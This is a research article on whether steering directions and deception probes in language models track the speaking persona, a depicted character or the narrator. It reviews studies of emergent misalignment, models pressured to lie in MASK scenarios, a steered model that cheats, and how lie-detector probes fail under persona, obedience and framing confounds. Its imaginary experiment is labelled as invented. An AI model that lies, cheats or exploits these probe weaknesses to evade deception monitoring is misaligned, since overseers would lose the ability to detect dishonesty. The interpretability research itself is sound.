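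The strong Gemma 3 feature made the model call itself a "harmful assistant", sometimes with a disclaimer that its cruel plans were hypothetical. Those disclaimers suggest that the feature may make the model play a villain while part of the Assistant persona remains. Conversely, in a Llama model trained on bad medical advice, adding a feature for claims about being an assistant cut misalignment from 23 to 2 percent. Steering studies should therefore measure signs of the Assistant alongside the trait, because a model that has become less like the Assistant can be mistaken for one that has become more evil.

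Vetter and colleagues then searched a million web pages for the texts that most activated the harmful features. Many were about villains, domination and manipulation, including descriptions of fictional characters on fan sites. They fine-tuned models on these pages to test whether the depictions would make the Assistant misaligned. Misalignment never exceeded 4.6 percent, even after they cleaned up the pages and added a suitable user request to each, and the model that reached 4.6 percent was incoherent in 32 percent of its replies. Fine-tuning on synthetic requests and answers based on the same pages produced up to 10.8 percent misalignment, with only 5 percent incoherence.

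Training on the unedited pages still raised the activation of 21 of the 23 features tested, so higher activation of a villain feature doesn't guarantee a villainous Assistant. Vetter and colleagues suggest that harmful fine-tuning attaches an existing persona to the assistant role, and that synthetic answers do this more efficiently than web pages. They couldn't tell whether the format or the machine-written wording made the difference.

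### Other ways to raise a cruelty score

The simplest alternative to a trait effect is added vocabulary. When a direction $v$ is added after the last layer, it changes the score $z_w$ of each possible next token $w$ by

$$\Delta z_w = \alpha\, u_w \cdot v$$

where $u_w$ is the token's output vector, leaving out a rescaling step. If $v$ = (2, 0) and the output vector for "cruel" is (0.5, 0.1), adding $v$ once raises the score by 1. That makes "cruel" about 2.7 times as likely relative to a word whose score stays the same. A judge may then find the text crueller even if nobody in it behaves any differently.

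Steering at the last layer is a useful control because it can affect conduct only through the words the model has already written. The experimenter adjusts its strength until it adds as many cruel words as steering at a middle layer does. If the model still behaves more cruelly under middle-layer steering, vocabulary isn't the whole explanation. The cheating result suggests that it isn't, since the steered model cheated without using desperate language. Sofroniew and colleagues also checked whether their directions brought in events from the original stories by steering the model while asking "What just happened?" It replied that it had no context, as it normally would.

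Steering could also change the tone of any text, whoever is speaking. *Steering at the Source* (Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026) found that three attention heads in one layer had a large effect on persona in Qwen2.5-7B, and three did in Llama-3.1-8B. The same heads contributed strongly to traits as different as evil, humour and helplessness. Izawa and colleagues call them Style Modulation Heads because they mostly change style, with little effect on facts or on following instructions.

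An "evil" direction might therefore raise a judge's score largely by changing the tone. One check is to steer the model while it writes something without characters, such as instructions for bleeding a radiator. If the instructions turn contemptuous, part of the effect is tone. Another is to compare steering at the three heads with ordinary steering during the landlord story. If steering at the heads changes how the landlord talks, but only ordinary steering changes whether he repairs the boiler, then style and conduct are at least partly separable. Izawa and colleagues evaluated replies, not stories, so this remains untested.

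Strong steering also damages text. In the study by Izawa and colleagues, coherence fell faster when they added a trait than when they suppressed it, and steering only the three heads preserved coherence better. Common benchmarks often didn't reveal the damage. Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, changed by at most 0.5 percent for every persona except hallucination, even at strengths where the text had become incoherent. Perplexity, a measure of how predictable the text is, wasn't a reliable sign of the damage either. Experimenters therefore need to judge coherence directly from the replies and stories.

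A steering direction can also have almost no effect. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) tested many stylistic traits and found that steering sometimes left the trait nearly absent or made the output incoherent, even at the best settings. Third-person perspective and screenplay format were among the traits for which steering was least effective in both models. If a cruelty direction doesn't change stories, the experimenter should first confirm that it changes something else.

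Steering may make a story's narrator cruel without making the character cruel. Suppose the steered model writes: "The landlord fixed the boiler that evening. The tenant, a snivelling man who had never earned a warm room in his life, didn't even thank him." The landlord behaves decently and only the narrator is cruel, but a judge who gives the whole passage one score will probably rate it crueller than the unsteered version.

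To score the landlord and the narrator separately, a second model can reduce the story to a neutral list of events, and a judge can score the landlord from that list. The judge then scores the narrator from the narration with the dialogue removed. Quoted speech needs its own score because, on the speaker reading, steering should change what the landlord says even if it doesn't change what happens to the tenant. A landlord who narrates his own story is both character and narrator, so the story task should ask for a narrator who takes no part in events.

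### How far studies have crossed replies with stories

No published study appears to have applied one trait direction to replies, roles, stories and judgements and scored the speaker, character and narrator separately, though several have done part of this. *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (2026) takes directions from answers given in role and tests them on the model's default character, using a questionnaire without role-play. Danilov and colleagues came closer by steering the Assistant, roles and stories with the same features, several of which affected the roles but not the story characters. But those were features of the Assistant rather than traits like cruelty, and the judge described each output as a whole.

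Moskvoretskii and colleagues crossed three ways of writing about a malicious character named Alex. They used a base model, OLMo-3-7B, which has no training as an assistant. The description format gives a hypothetical situation for Alex, the dialogue format is a transcript with lines for Alex to speak, and the narration format tells what happens to Alex. They built an "evil" direction from each format and tested it on all three. The figures are increases in the judge's score, out of 100:

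| Direction built from | Tested on description | Tested on dialogue | Tested on narration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description | +11.2 | +21.5 | +6.7 |
| Dialogue | +8.8 | +18.8 | +3.7 |
| Narration | +7.7 | +25.5 | +5.8 |

The increase for the dialogue direction on narration was not statistically significant (p = 0.064), but all the others were. The researchers scaled the directions to equal length, so length can't explain the differences.

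The narration direction had a larger effect than the dialogue direction on both dialogue and narration. If the model used separate directions for speaking and telling, each should work best on its own format. The result instead fits a single shared concept, which the narration format may capture better. However, the gaps between directions are small given that individual answers varied by 18 to 35 points.

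Every direction had its largest effect on dialogue. This might mean that the directions influence speech more than events, as the speaker reading predicts, or that the dialogue rubric was easier to satisfy. The experiment has no separate score for the narrator, so it can't show whether steering made Alex or the narrator crueller. It also doesn't include the Assistant. Moskvoretskii and colleagues did steer the finished chat model with directions from the description format, but they didn't compare its replies with its stories.

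Both this study and the emotion study build a direction from depictions of a trait and test it on the model's replies. Nobody appears to have done the reverse, which would mean building a direction from replies in which the Assistant is cruel to users without describing cruelty, then testing it on stories. If steering with that direction made landlords in stories turn off the heating while the narrator stayed humane, neither the Assistant reading nor the speaker reading could explain the result.

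## How prompt framing creates false differences, and the controls

To build a direction from cruel replies and test it on stories, researchers need prompts that make the Assistant cruel and prompts that ask for stories. They can mistake any difference between those prompts for a difference between enacted and depicted cruelty.

Lie detectors are the best-documented case. Most are linear probes that separate a model's honest statements from its dishonest ones. They are usually scored by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a randomly chosen honest answer and a randomly chosen lie in the right order. Guessing gives 0.5, and a score near 0 means the probe ranks almost every pair backwards.

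### Fixed prompt wording

If every cruel reply follows one prompt and every kind reply follows another, a probe can separate them by detecting the prompt. In a popular method for training lie detectors, from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, the prompt is the only difference between the two classes. The same true statement follows two prompts. One reads "Pretend you are an honest person making statements about the world," and the other says "deceptive" instead of "honest". The probe learns to tell the two apart from activations on the statement, excluding its last five tokens.

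In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained 2,000 probes of this kind on Gemma 2 9B, varying the prompts, the statements, the layer and the tokens. The choice of prompts explained 70.6 percent of the variation in performance, and no other factor explained more than 3 percent. The result was nearly the same on Llama 3.3 70B.

Natarajan and colleagues infer that the probes detect an intent to deceive, since the topic of the statements hardly matters. But the result would look the same if the probes detected an instruction to deceive, because only the instruction differs between the two sides of the contrast. Probes built from harmless contrasts, such as joking or not knowing, behaved differently from the deception probes, so the deception probes don't respond to just any instruction.

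A result that changes when someone rewords the prompt is the clearest sign of this problem. The basic control is to write several prompts for each condition and keep some out of training, much as Danilov and colleagues did with their rephrasing filter. A stronger control uses the same prompt for both conditions. *Telling FIBS* (2026) gave models a hint that pushed them towards a wrong answer, then sampled each prompt up to 16 times to get both an honest and a deceptive answer to the same question. For cruelty, an experimenter could sample many replies from a landlord whose character the prompt leaves open, and compare the cruel ones with the kind ones.

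### When the reply gives the answer away

The wording of the replies can also create false differences. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) built persona directions for four open models by having each model play deceptive and honest roles and taking the difference between the average activations. One test uses replies in which a model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question. Some of these denials are lies, because the model gives the right answer when nothing pushes it to lie.

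In Llama 3.3 70B, 125 of the 139 lies were denials of knowledge, compared with 135 of the 2,000 honest answers. Checking whether a reply denies knowledge, without reading any activations, separates lies from honest answers with an AUROC of 0.916. The main persona direction, built partly from roles that feign ignorance, scored 0.912.

Al Zami and colleagues then kept only the replies that read exactly "I do not know the answer." This left 78 lies and 112 honest denials, and the persona direction's score fell to 0.721. They scored 1,000 random directions on the same replies, and the middle 95 percent of those scores reached as high as 0.733. So the persona direction had mostly been detecting what this kind of liar says.

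A direction for knowledge worked better. They asked the model 60 questions it could answer and 60 that nobody could answer, gave every question the same denial as its reply, and subtracted one set's average activations from the other's. This direction scored 0.793 on the identical replies. It also beat the random directions on Mistral (0.840 against 0.755) and narrowly on Qwen (0.602 against 0.584), but not on Gemma, where the test had only 34 lies. The persona result also held on Qwen, but on Mistral one persona direction beat the random ones.

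The identical replies still answer different questions, so the knowledge direction may partly track the topic. Even so, the design is a good template for trait experiments. A landlord can say "The heating will be back tomorrow" while lying or while believing it. A direction should separate the two cases if it encodes the lie, but not if it encodes the way liars talk.

### Obedience to an instruction

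Models usually play a cruel character because they are prompted to, so their cruel replies also follow instructions. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) show how badly this can distort a probe's results. They wrote 15 personas with false beliefs, including a flat-earther, a wizard from Harry Potter and a Ptolemaic astronomer. Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B each answered 1,486 questions once as the Assistant and once as a persona, for a total of 8,916 replies.

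Most of the eight published probes the researchers tested could separate the Assistant's true answers from the personas' false ones. But every false answer followed a persona prompt, so a probe could separate the two using the system prompt alone. In a second test, the researchers therefore put both answers after the persona's prompt.

A third test measures obedience directly. The prompt asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the probe compares "(13)", which is right but disobedient, with "[11]", which is wrong but obedient. These are some of the results for Llama:

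| What the probe learned from | Each reply after its own prompt | Both replies after the persona's prompt | Obedience test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| The model's answer to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Role-plays with a reason to lie | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
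| Plain facts, plus orders to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

All but one of the earlier probes scored below chance on the obedience test, and the exception ranked the personas' ordinary replies backwards. The last row is the researchers' own probe, whose training data include questions where the prompt demands the wrong answer. Each question appears with both answers, labelled by whether they are true, so giving the true answer always means disobeying the prompt. The probe's perfect score on the obedience test is therefore unsurprising, but its training data contained no personas, so its score of 0.976 on the personas is good evidence that the extra questions helped.

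Obedience probably isn't the only problem. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe scored at least 0.99 on the obedience test and two similar tests for other confounds, but only 0.171 when both replies followed the persona's prompt.

Whether a probe fails also depends on how a lie is defined. Von Klinski and colleagues define it as a statement that contradicts what the Assistant would normally say, so a probe that follows the flat-earther's opinion fails by definition. On the speaker reading, the probe should follow that opinion. The choice of probe therefore affects the answer to the earlier question about Darwin and the aether. When Llama was playing the astronomer, the new probe ranked the true answer above the false one almost every time (0.998), as it should if it tracks the model's own knowledge. But each test was a single question and answer, so a long conversation might still change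 the result.

Obedience may also explain an error that Natarajan and colleagues found. A prompt told the model to act as a Boeing spokesperson and protect the company's reputation, even if that meant leaving things out. The model admitted that Boeing had known about software problems before two crashes, and the standard probe flagged this truthful answer as deceptive.

The control breaks the link between the trait and the instruction. An experimenter can follow a prompt that asks for a cruel landlord with a kind line, and a prompt that asks for a kind landlord with a cruel line. It also helps to include cruelty that no prompt asked for. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) does this for lies, training probes on instructed and on spontaneous deception and testing each on the other type.

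Training a model to lie removes the need for an instruction to lie in the prompt, but it may also change what the model believes. *Did you lie* surveyed seven families of models trained to misbehave and, for most families, found only limited evidence that the models believed the opposite of what they said.

### Text the model did not write itself

Supplying the replies keeps the words fixed, but the model then processes text it might never have produced, and its activations may reflect how unexpected that text is. In the stress test, Llama gave the Assistant's honest reply a higher likelihood than the persona's false one in 83 percent of pairs, so a probe could do well by detecting predictability alone.

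If a score rises and falls with the probability the model assigns to the text, predictability may be the cause. Von Klinski and colleagues checked whether it mattered that the model hadn't written the text. They put both replies after the ordinary Assistant prompt, so that the false replies were now the foreign ones. The average score over all the probes was 0.798, compared with 0.676 after the persona's prompt, so foreign text alone doesn't explain the failures. Which of the two replies is out of place matters more, so the experimenter should run the comparison with each reply out of place in turn.

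*AgentDecept* (2026) had the open model GLM-4.7-Flash read transcripts of Google's Gemini working as an agent. A probe on GLM's activations detected falsified work with an AUROC of 0.979, but it caught only 57 percent of cases when set to raise few false alarms. GLM hadn't falsified anything, so the probe must have detected dishonesty in the text rather than a disposition of GLM.

Training on the model's own lies doesn't guarantee a better detector either. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned detectors on lies that open models had produced, but the detectors barely beat prompted ones on new kinds of cases.

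### Position in the chat format

In a chat model's input, special markers surround every turn and affect the activations of the text between them. If the role-play is in the Assistant's turn and the story is in the user's message, a difference between their activations may come from the markers. A sign of this is that the reading changes when the same words are moved from one turn to another.

*The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) isolates this effect by keeping a passage identical and changing only the role label around it. The same design suits trait experiments. Mr Harrow's lines should appear in both the user's turn and the Assistant's turn, whether the model is playing him or telling a story about him. Repeating the test on several models is worthwhile because each model family uses different markers.

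Which tokens a probe reads can matter even more than the format. Von Klinski and colleagues started with a truth probe that read the last word of each statement and scored 0.628 on the personas. When the probe instead read the marker at the end of the turn, the score rose to 0.900. Also training the probe in chat format left the score almost unchanged, at 0.899.

The choice of which tokens a probe reads can reverse a result. In *A deception probe result changed*, forcing answers into a fixed template raised a probe's AUROC by 0.207 when the probe averaged over the whole reply, but lowered it by 0.192 when the probe used only the last four tokens. An experimenter should therefore choose the tokens before seeing the results and also report the results for other choices.

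### Fictional genre

Fiction differs from factual text in vocabulary, style and the kind of thinking it requires. A cruelty direction found by comparing fictional villains with ordinary Assistant replies will include these differences. Researchers can detect this by checking whether the direction is also active during harmless fiction, such as a story about a kind landlord.

Lie detectors have this problem too. Natarajan and colleagues found that the standard probe flagged many innocent examples of fiction as deceptive. *Is this lie detector really just a lie detector* describes a similar detector that seemed to respond whenever the model was doing something other than recalling facts. Adding training data made it more specific, but the improvement didn't carry over to other domains.

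The control is to include both cruelty and kindness in every genre. Suppose that a direction gives these average projections:

| | Cruel landlord | Kind landlord | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Story | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Role-play and story differ by 3 for both the cruel and the kind passages, and cruelty adds 1 in both formats, so the 3 points come from the framing. Someone who compares only the cruel passages might conclude that the direction encodes enacted cruelty. A larger difference in one row than in the other would be evidence for an effect on cruelty itself.

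Adding a row for factual text, such as a tribunal's record of what a landlord did, would show whether the direction depends on fiction specifically or on any account of someone's behavior.

### The presence of an addressee

When a model plays Mr Harrow, he is usually talking to someone, while a story may have no listener except the reader. A direction that separates the two cases might therefore track whether the speaker is doing something to another person, which is easy to mistake for cruelty or deceit.

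This matters especially for lies, because deception requires someone to deceive. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) argues that a model playing a liar may not intend to deceive anyone, any more than an actor or a novelist does.

One example comes from MASK, a set of scenarios that pressure models to lie. The prompt casts the model as a secret service agent, and the President asks whether there has been a security breach. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the President that everything was secure, but it also wrote that the agent snapped to attention and kept a steady gaze. These stage directions suggest that it was writing fiction for the user. The user knew about the breach because the prompt described it, so the reply deceived only the President, who is a fictional character.

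Smith and colleagues also asked several models whether they would expect to see such prompts in real use. Most judged most types of MASK prompt to be much less plausible than prompts from real users. But the question itself may cause a model to represent the prompt as suspicious, so the answers don't show what the model represents while playing the agent.

Other prompts may change what the model believes instead of making it lie. Smith and colleagues found that when a system prompt identified Gemini as Qwen, a model from another company, it was very hard to get Gemini to admit otherwise. They therefore suggest that Gemini's claim to be Qwen is better described as honest.

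In *Position*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) tested two deception probes from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues on false statements that shouldn't deceive anyone. Both probes wrongly flagged 87 to 100 percent of the replies as deceptive when the model was being sarcastic, playing a game of giving wrong answers, or reciting a lying character's line as an actor. When the model translated or paraphrased similar lies, the probes flagged fewer than 36 percent.

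Gupta and colleagues conclude that these probes don't detect an intent to deceive. The gap between reciting and translating partly fits the idea that they detect a speaker telling a lie, since a student who recites a false excuse to a teacher is lying, whereas a translator only passes the lie on. But the printed translation and paraphrase also contain honest remarks to the user, and averaging over the whole reply would dilute any signal from the lie. Applying the probes only to the tokens of the excuse would settle whether dilution explains the gap.

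To control for the addressee, an experimenter can leave the wording of Mr Harrow's promise about the heating unchanged and vary who hears it. Mr Harrow can make the promise to the tenant, practise it alone, or repeat it to a friend who knows it is false. Only the tenant is deceived, so a direction that is equally active in all three cases doesn't track deception.

### Trait intensity

A role prompt may produce more of the trait than a narration prompt. If Mr Harrow threatens the tenant in every sentence of the role-play but only once a page in the narration, a direction for cruelty will be more active in the role-play even if the model represents cruelty identically in both. In that case, the difference should shrink when the experimenter compares equally cruel passages.

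If projections rise by 0.02 for each point on a judge's 100-point scale, and the role-plays average 80 while the stories average 50, the role-plays will project 0.6 further without any effect of framing. A regression can separate the two:

$$p_i = \beta_0 + \beta_1 s_i + \beta_2 F_i + \varepsilon_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the projection of passage $i$, $s_i$ is its cruelty score, $F_i$ is 1 for role-play and 0 for a story, and $\varepsilon_i$ is the residual. The framing effect at equal cruelty is $\beta_2$. The judge's scores are noisy, so the correction will usually be too small, and some of the difference in cruelty will still look like framing. It is safer to create mild and severe versions in both formats and compare the formats only where their scores overlap.

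How intensely a model plays a role doesn't always explain the results. Al Zami and colleagues normally kept only replies that a judge considered fully in role, but including weaker performances changed the average results by at most 0.02 for three of the models. The persona direction failed on Qwen, where only 28 percent of replies were fully in role, and it still did worse than an ordinary probe after a better prompt raised that share to 69 percent.

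### A probe that fails only on the new framing

Nobody can list every confound in advance, so the best general protection is to train the probe on some framings and test it on others. A probe that relies on a quirk of the training framings should fail on framings that lack it.

Suppose a layer holds two numbers. The first is 1 when the current speaker is cruel, the second is 2 when the prompt has asked for cruelty, and each is 0 otherwise. An experimenter trains a difference-of-means probe on ordinary replies and role-plays, where the speaker is cruel only when the prompt asks for it. Cruel passages give (1, 2) and kind ones give (0, 0), so the probe's direction is (1, 2). Along that direction, cruel passages score 5 and kind ones score 0, which puts the halfway point at 2.5.

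| Passage | Activations | Score | Probe's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play, cruel landlord | (1, 2) | 5 | Cruel, correct |
| Role-play, kind landlord | (0, 0) | 0 | Kind, correct |
| Kind tenant in a story about a cruel landlord | (0, 2) | 4 | Cruel, wrong |
| Cruel brother in a story about a kind landlord | (1, 0) | 1 | Kind, wrong |

The probe classifies every reply and role-play correctly, including those that weren't in its training data. It fails on the stories because one prompt covers several speakers, some of whom don't have the trait the prompt asked for. The experimenter might conclude that stories use a different representation of cruelty, although the first number works the same way in replies, role-plays and stories.

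The remedy is to break the link within the training framings and use the stories only for testing. Adding disobedient replies, with activations (1, 0) and (0, 2), changes the direction to (1, 0), which also classifies the stories correctly. Von Klinski and colleagues did the same by adding orders to answer wrongly, then testing the probe on personas that were not in its training data. If a probe still fails on stories after this, a real difference in representation becomes more likely.

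Failures like this are common. In *Cross dataset transfer evaluation of deception probes*, probes from three datasets and five models averaged between 0.88 and 0.91 on new examples from their own dataset, but only 0.468 on the other datasets. Eleven of the 30 tests across datasets scored below 0.5. A score well below 0.5 suggests that the probe relies on a cue that goes with the opposite label in the new data. For example, Ying and colleagues trained a probe on statements by a model pretending to be dishonest, and it scored about 0.28 on ordinary facts.

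The experimenter should always leave one framing out of training, because training on every framing can show that one direction works for all of them but not that it would work on a new one. The choice of framings also matters. When Al Zami and colleagues increased the number of role-play questions from 30 to 150, adding more varied questions improved the persona direction no more than adding questions of the original kind.

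Comparing the angles of directions from different framings is a tempting shortcut, but the ordinary cosine can mislead. It counts every dimension equally, including the many along which activations hardly vary. Ying and colleagues weight the dimensions by $\Sigma$, the covariance of the activations in the test data:

$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A, w_B) = \frac{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top \Sigma\, w_B}}$$

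This measure explained 98 percent of the variation in how well probes transferred between datasets, compared with 56 percent for the ordinary cosine. Al Zami and colleagues also found that it explained more than the cosine, but the gap was smaller (67 against 41 percent). Two directions that look nearly perpendicular may therefore still classify passages similarly.

### Neutral and shuffled prompts

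Neutral prompts isolate the effect of framing. For example, the model can play a landlord who reads a gas meter, and then tell a story about one. Neither passage involves cruelty, so cruelty can't explain any difference between their activations. Natarajan and colleagues use a simple version of this control, setting each probe's zero point at its median score on ordinary instructions.

Shuffling the words of a role prompt tests whether its vocabulary alone can raise the cruelty reading. If a scrambled description of Mr Harrow raises the reading as much as the original does, the model doesn't need to take on the role to produce the effect. The scrambled description should be compared with a scrambled neutral prompt, because the strangeness of scrambled text could also affect the reading.

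The experimenter can also shuffle the labels by assigning prompts to the "cruel" and "kind" sides at random and rebuilding the direction many times. Moving whole prompts rather than single replies matters because replies to the same prompt resemble each other, and splitting them up would make chance results look smaller than they are. Al Zami and colleagues built 1,000 directions from shuffled halves of their questions, and none did as well as the knowledge direction on the identical replies. They chose this test only after the one they had planned proved uninformative, which weakens the evidence slightly.

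### Removing what neutral text contains

If neutral role-plays and neutral stories differ along certain directions, the experimenter can remove those directions from the activations:

$$h' = h - \sum_i (h \cdot u_i)\, u_i$$

The $u_i$ are perpendicular directions of length 1. Sofroniew and colleagues used this method to remove the main variation in unemotional dialogues from their emotion directions.

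Al Zami and colleagues computed a direction for the wording of a denial and removed it from the knowledge direction. On the full set of replies, the knowledge direction's AUROC fell from 0.865 to 0.349, so its success there had depended on wording. On the identical replies, AUROC barely changed, from 0.793 to 0.792.

The method can also remove part of the trait. If cruelty lies along (1, 0) and the difference between neutral role-plays and stories lies along (0.6, 0.8), removing the second direction from the first leaves (0.64, −0.48), which is 80 percent of the original length. A weaker result after removal therefore doesn't prove that the original result was an artefact. The experimenter should also check whether the cleaned direction still separates cruel from kind passages within each format.

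### Matched random directions

Random directions often perform better than one would expect. On the full set of hazardous questions, the middle 95 percent of Al Zami and colleagues' random directions had AUROCs as high as 0.926. The persona direction's AUROC of 0.912 looks excellent on its own, but it was within the range of chance. Many directions separate denials from other replies because the two differ in so many ways.

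Danilov and colleagues found that random directions can also look effective in steering tests. A harder test is to compare a trait direction with directions built by the same procedure. Al Zami and colleagues drew 35 roles at random from those used for the Assistant Axis, split them into two groups, and built directions from them in the usual way. Averaged over five datasets, the deception direction scored 0.899, and 97.5 percent of the random-role directions scored below 0.814. However, when roles were added at random, about one in six additions improved a direction as much as the ten roles the researchers had added themselves. For cruelty, a suitable comparison would be a direction that separates landlords by hobby, such as those who fish from those who collect stamps.

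### Framing that can't be removed

All of these controls have a limit. Suppose an experimenter takes the sentence "The heating will be back tomorrow" in a role-play and in a story, and deletes everything that distinguishes the two: the role assignment, the turn markers, the narrator and the quotation marks. The model then receives the same tokens in both conditions and computes the same activations, so the experiment can no longer test whether playing a character differs from telling a story about one.

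If the model could still play Mr Harrow without a given prompt feature, that feature should vary or be the same in both conditions. Stage directions, the word "pretend" and an order to be cruel are all features of this kind. But the context still has to establish that Mr Harrow is the speaker in a role-play and that the narrator is a different person in a story. Removing every activation direction that separates neutral role-plays from neutral stories could also erase this information about who is speaking.

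An experimenter can signal the difference between depicted and enacted traits in several ways. A name before the line, a sentence at the start of the conversation or a pair of quotation marks can each show who is speaking. If a probe trained with some of these signals also works with the others, it probably doesn't depend on any one of them.

It is sometimes unclear whether a feature of the prompt belongs to the framing or to the thing under study. If the user knows that Mr Harrow's promise is fiction, this knowledge could be a confound in an experiment on cruelty. In an experiment on deception, it is part of what is being studied, because it makes the promise a performance rather than a lie. Gupta and colleagues recommend writing down what a definition excludes, along with two to five rival explanations. Doing this before the data come in prevents the experimenter from deciding afterwards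 that an inconvenient difference was only framing.

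## A full experiment worked through with numbers

The following imaginary experiment tests whether a direction built from the Assistant's own cruelty fits the speaker reading or the shared-concept reading. All its counts, scores and intervals are invented. Only the findings of named studies are real.

### The passages

In every scenario, someone doing Mr Harrow's job answers a tenant's message and can book or cancel repairs. This is either the Assistant as itself, the Assistant playing Mr Harrow, or Mr Harrow in a story with a humane narrator.

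Each passage opens with a short repair record. In the kind version, the record shows that the landlord (or the Assistant) has booked an engineer for tomorrow. In the cruel version, the same party has cancelled the engineer because the flat will fetch more rent once it is empty. The tenant gets the same answer either way:

| Kind of passage | Sentence on which the experimenter reads the activations |
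|---|---|
| Assistant | The heating will be back tomorrow. |
| Played role | The heating will be back tomorrow. |
| Story, quoted speech | Mr Harrow said, "The heating will be back tomorrow." |
| Story, reported speech | Mr Harrow told her that the heating would be back the next day. |

The story needs two forms because Mr Harrow speaks the words in quotation marks, while the narrator speaks the reported sentence. Nobody comments on the cancelled repair, so the text contains nothing to activate a direction for described cruelty.

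Half of the scenarios involve no lie. In one of these, the tenant hears that the spare heater is gone, which is true in both versions. In one version the landlord has lent it to a family with a newborn, and in the other the landlord threw it away after the tenant asked for it. Because half of the scenarios contain no lie, a perfect lie detector would score an AUROC of 0.75, and a cruelty probe has to score higher than that.

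Every passage appears in four framings, none of which asks for cruelty:

1. A one-sentence request in the user's message.
2. The same request in a system prompt.
3. Two example exchanges without a request.
4. A form with labelled fields for speaker and setting.

The experiment crosses 30 scenarios with four kinds of passage, two versions and four framings, which gives 960 passages. Six scenarios (192 passages) are used in a pilot to choose the layer, the steering strength and the wording of the story requests. The results come from the other 24 scenarios (768 passages).

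The experimenter trains each probe on one kind of passage, using 16 scenarios in three framings (96 passages), and tests it on the other eight scenarios in the fourth framing (16 passages of each kind). Holding out each third of the scenarios with each framing gives 12 splits. Every version of a scenario stays on the same side of a split. Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026) took the same precaution in *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* by keeping all the prompts about one patient together.

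### Probe transfer and cosine

Each test set has eight cruel and eight kind passages, which make 64 pairs. If the probe ranks the cruel passage higher in 56 of them, its AUROC is 56/64, or 0.875. Averaging over the 12 splits might give any of these three sets of results:

| Invented results | Favours the speaker reading | Favours a shared concept | False dissociation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant probe, tested on the Assistant | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
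| Assistant probe, tested on the played role | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| Assistant probe, tested on quoted speech | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Assistant probe, tested on reported speech | 0.54 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Reported-speech probe, tested on the Assistant | 0.56 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| Cosine between the two directions, corrected | 0.15 | 0.85 | 0.76 |

The cosine needs correcting because directions from small samples are noisy. Two directions for the same thing, built from different halves of the scenarios, won't have a cosine of 1. If the halves agree at 0.81 for the Assistant and 0.64 for reported speech, the highest cosine to expect between the two is

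$$\sqrt{0.81 \times 0.64} = 0.72$$

A raw cosine of 0.61, also computed from different halves, then becomes 0.61/0.72, or 0.85.

Even the corrected figure isn't enough to support a conclusion. Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, built directions for the same behaviours from seven types of prompt, and the directions differed but steered about equally well overall. A low cosine between two directions can therefore come from differences in the prompts used to build them.

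### Scoring the steered outputs

For the steering test, the model writes its own replies, role-plays and stories under four conditions: no steering, or steering with the Assistant direction, the reported-speech direction or a random direction of equal length. Each direction comes from scenarios and framings other than the one it steers. The experimenter collects 50 outputs for every combination, or 57,600 in total. A single output per prompt would not be enough because it confuses the effect of the prompt with the randomness of sampling, as *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) argues.

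A judge model labels the conduct in each output as cruel or not, and the score is the percentage labelled cruel. For stories, the judge labels the landlord and the narrator separately.

Evidence is mixed on how well such judges match human ratings. *PERSONA* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.91 between a judge and experts on 200 responses. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) reports a correlation of only 0.51 between judges and ordinary raters, partly because the human ratings were noisy.

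A judge that is too harsh on everything does little damage here. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, points out that a constant bias cancels when the same judge rates a model before and after a change. But the experimenter also has to compare replies with stories, and the judge may be better at spotting cruelty in one than in the other. If $\theta$ is the true share of cruel outputs, $q_1$ the share of cruel outputs the judge catches and $q_0$ the share of harmless ones it clears, the judge reports

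$$p = \theta q_1 + (1-\theta)(1-q_0)$$

The measured change is therefore the true change in $\theta$ multiplied by $J = q_1 + q_0 - 1$. If $J$ is 0.9 for replies and 0.5 for stories, a true rise of 30 points in both is measured as 27 points in replies and 15 in stories. The 12-point gap comes entirely from the difference in $J$.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that such gaps occur in practice. On biology questions, one judge's $J$ was 0.09 for one model's answers and 0.38 for another's. The remedy is to have people label a few hundred replies and as many stories, then estimate $J$ separately for replies and for stories. The labelers should not know which outputs were steered or what the judge decided. *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (2026) used raters who were blind in this way, and its judge recovered 82 percent of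 the trait expressions they confirmed.

It also helps to use several judges and more than one wording of their instructions. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), rewording the instructions reversed the majority verdict in 5 of 20 cases. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) attributes 43.8 percent of the variance in a safety score to the choice of judge. Wording alone accounted for less than 0.5 percent, but differences in how wording affected each judge accounted for another 12.4 percent.

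### The interaction

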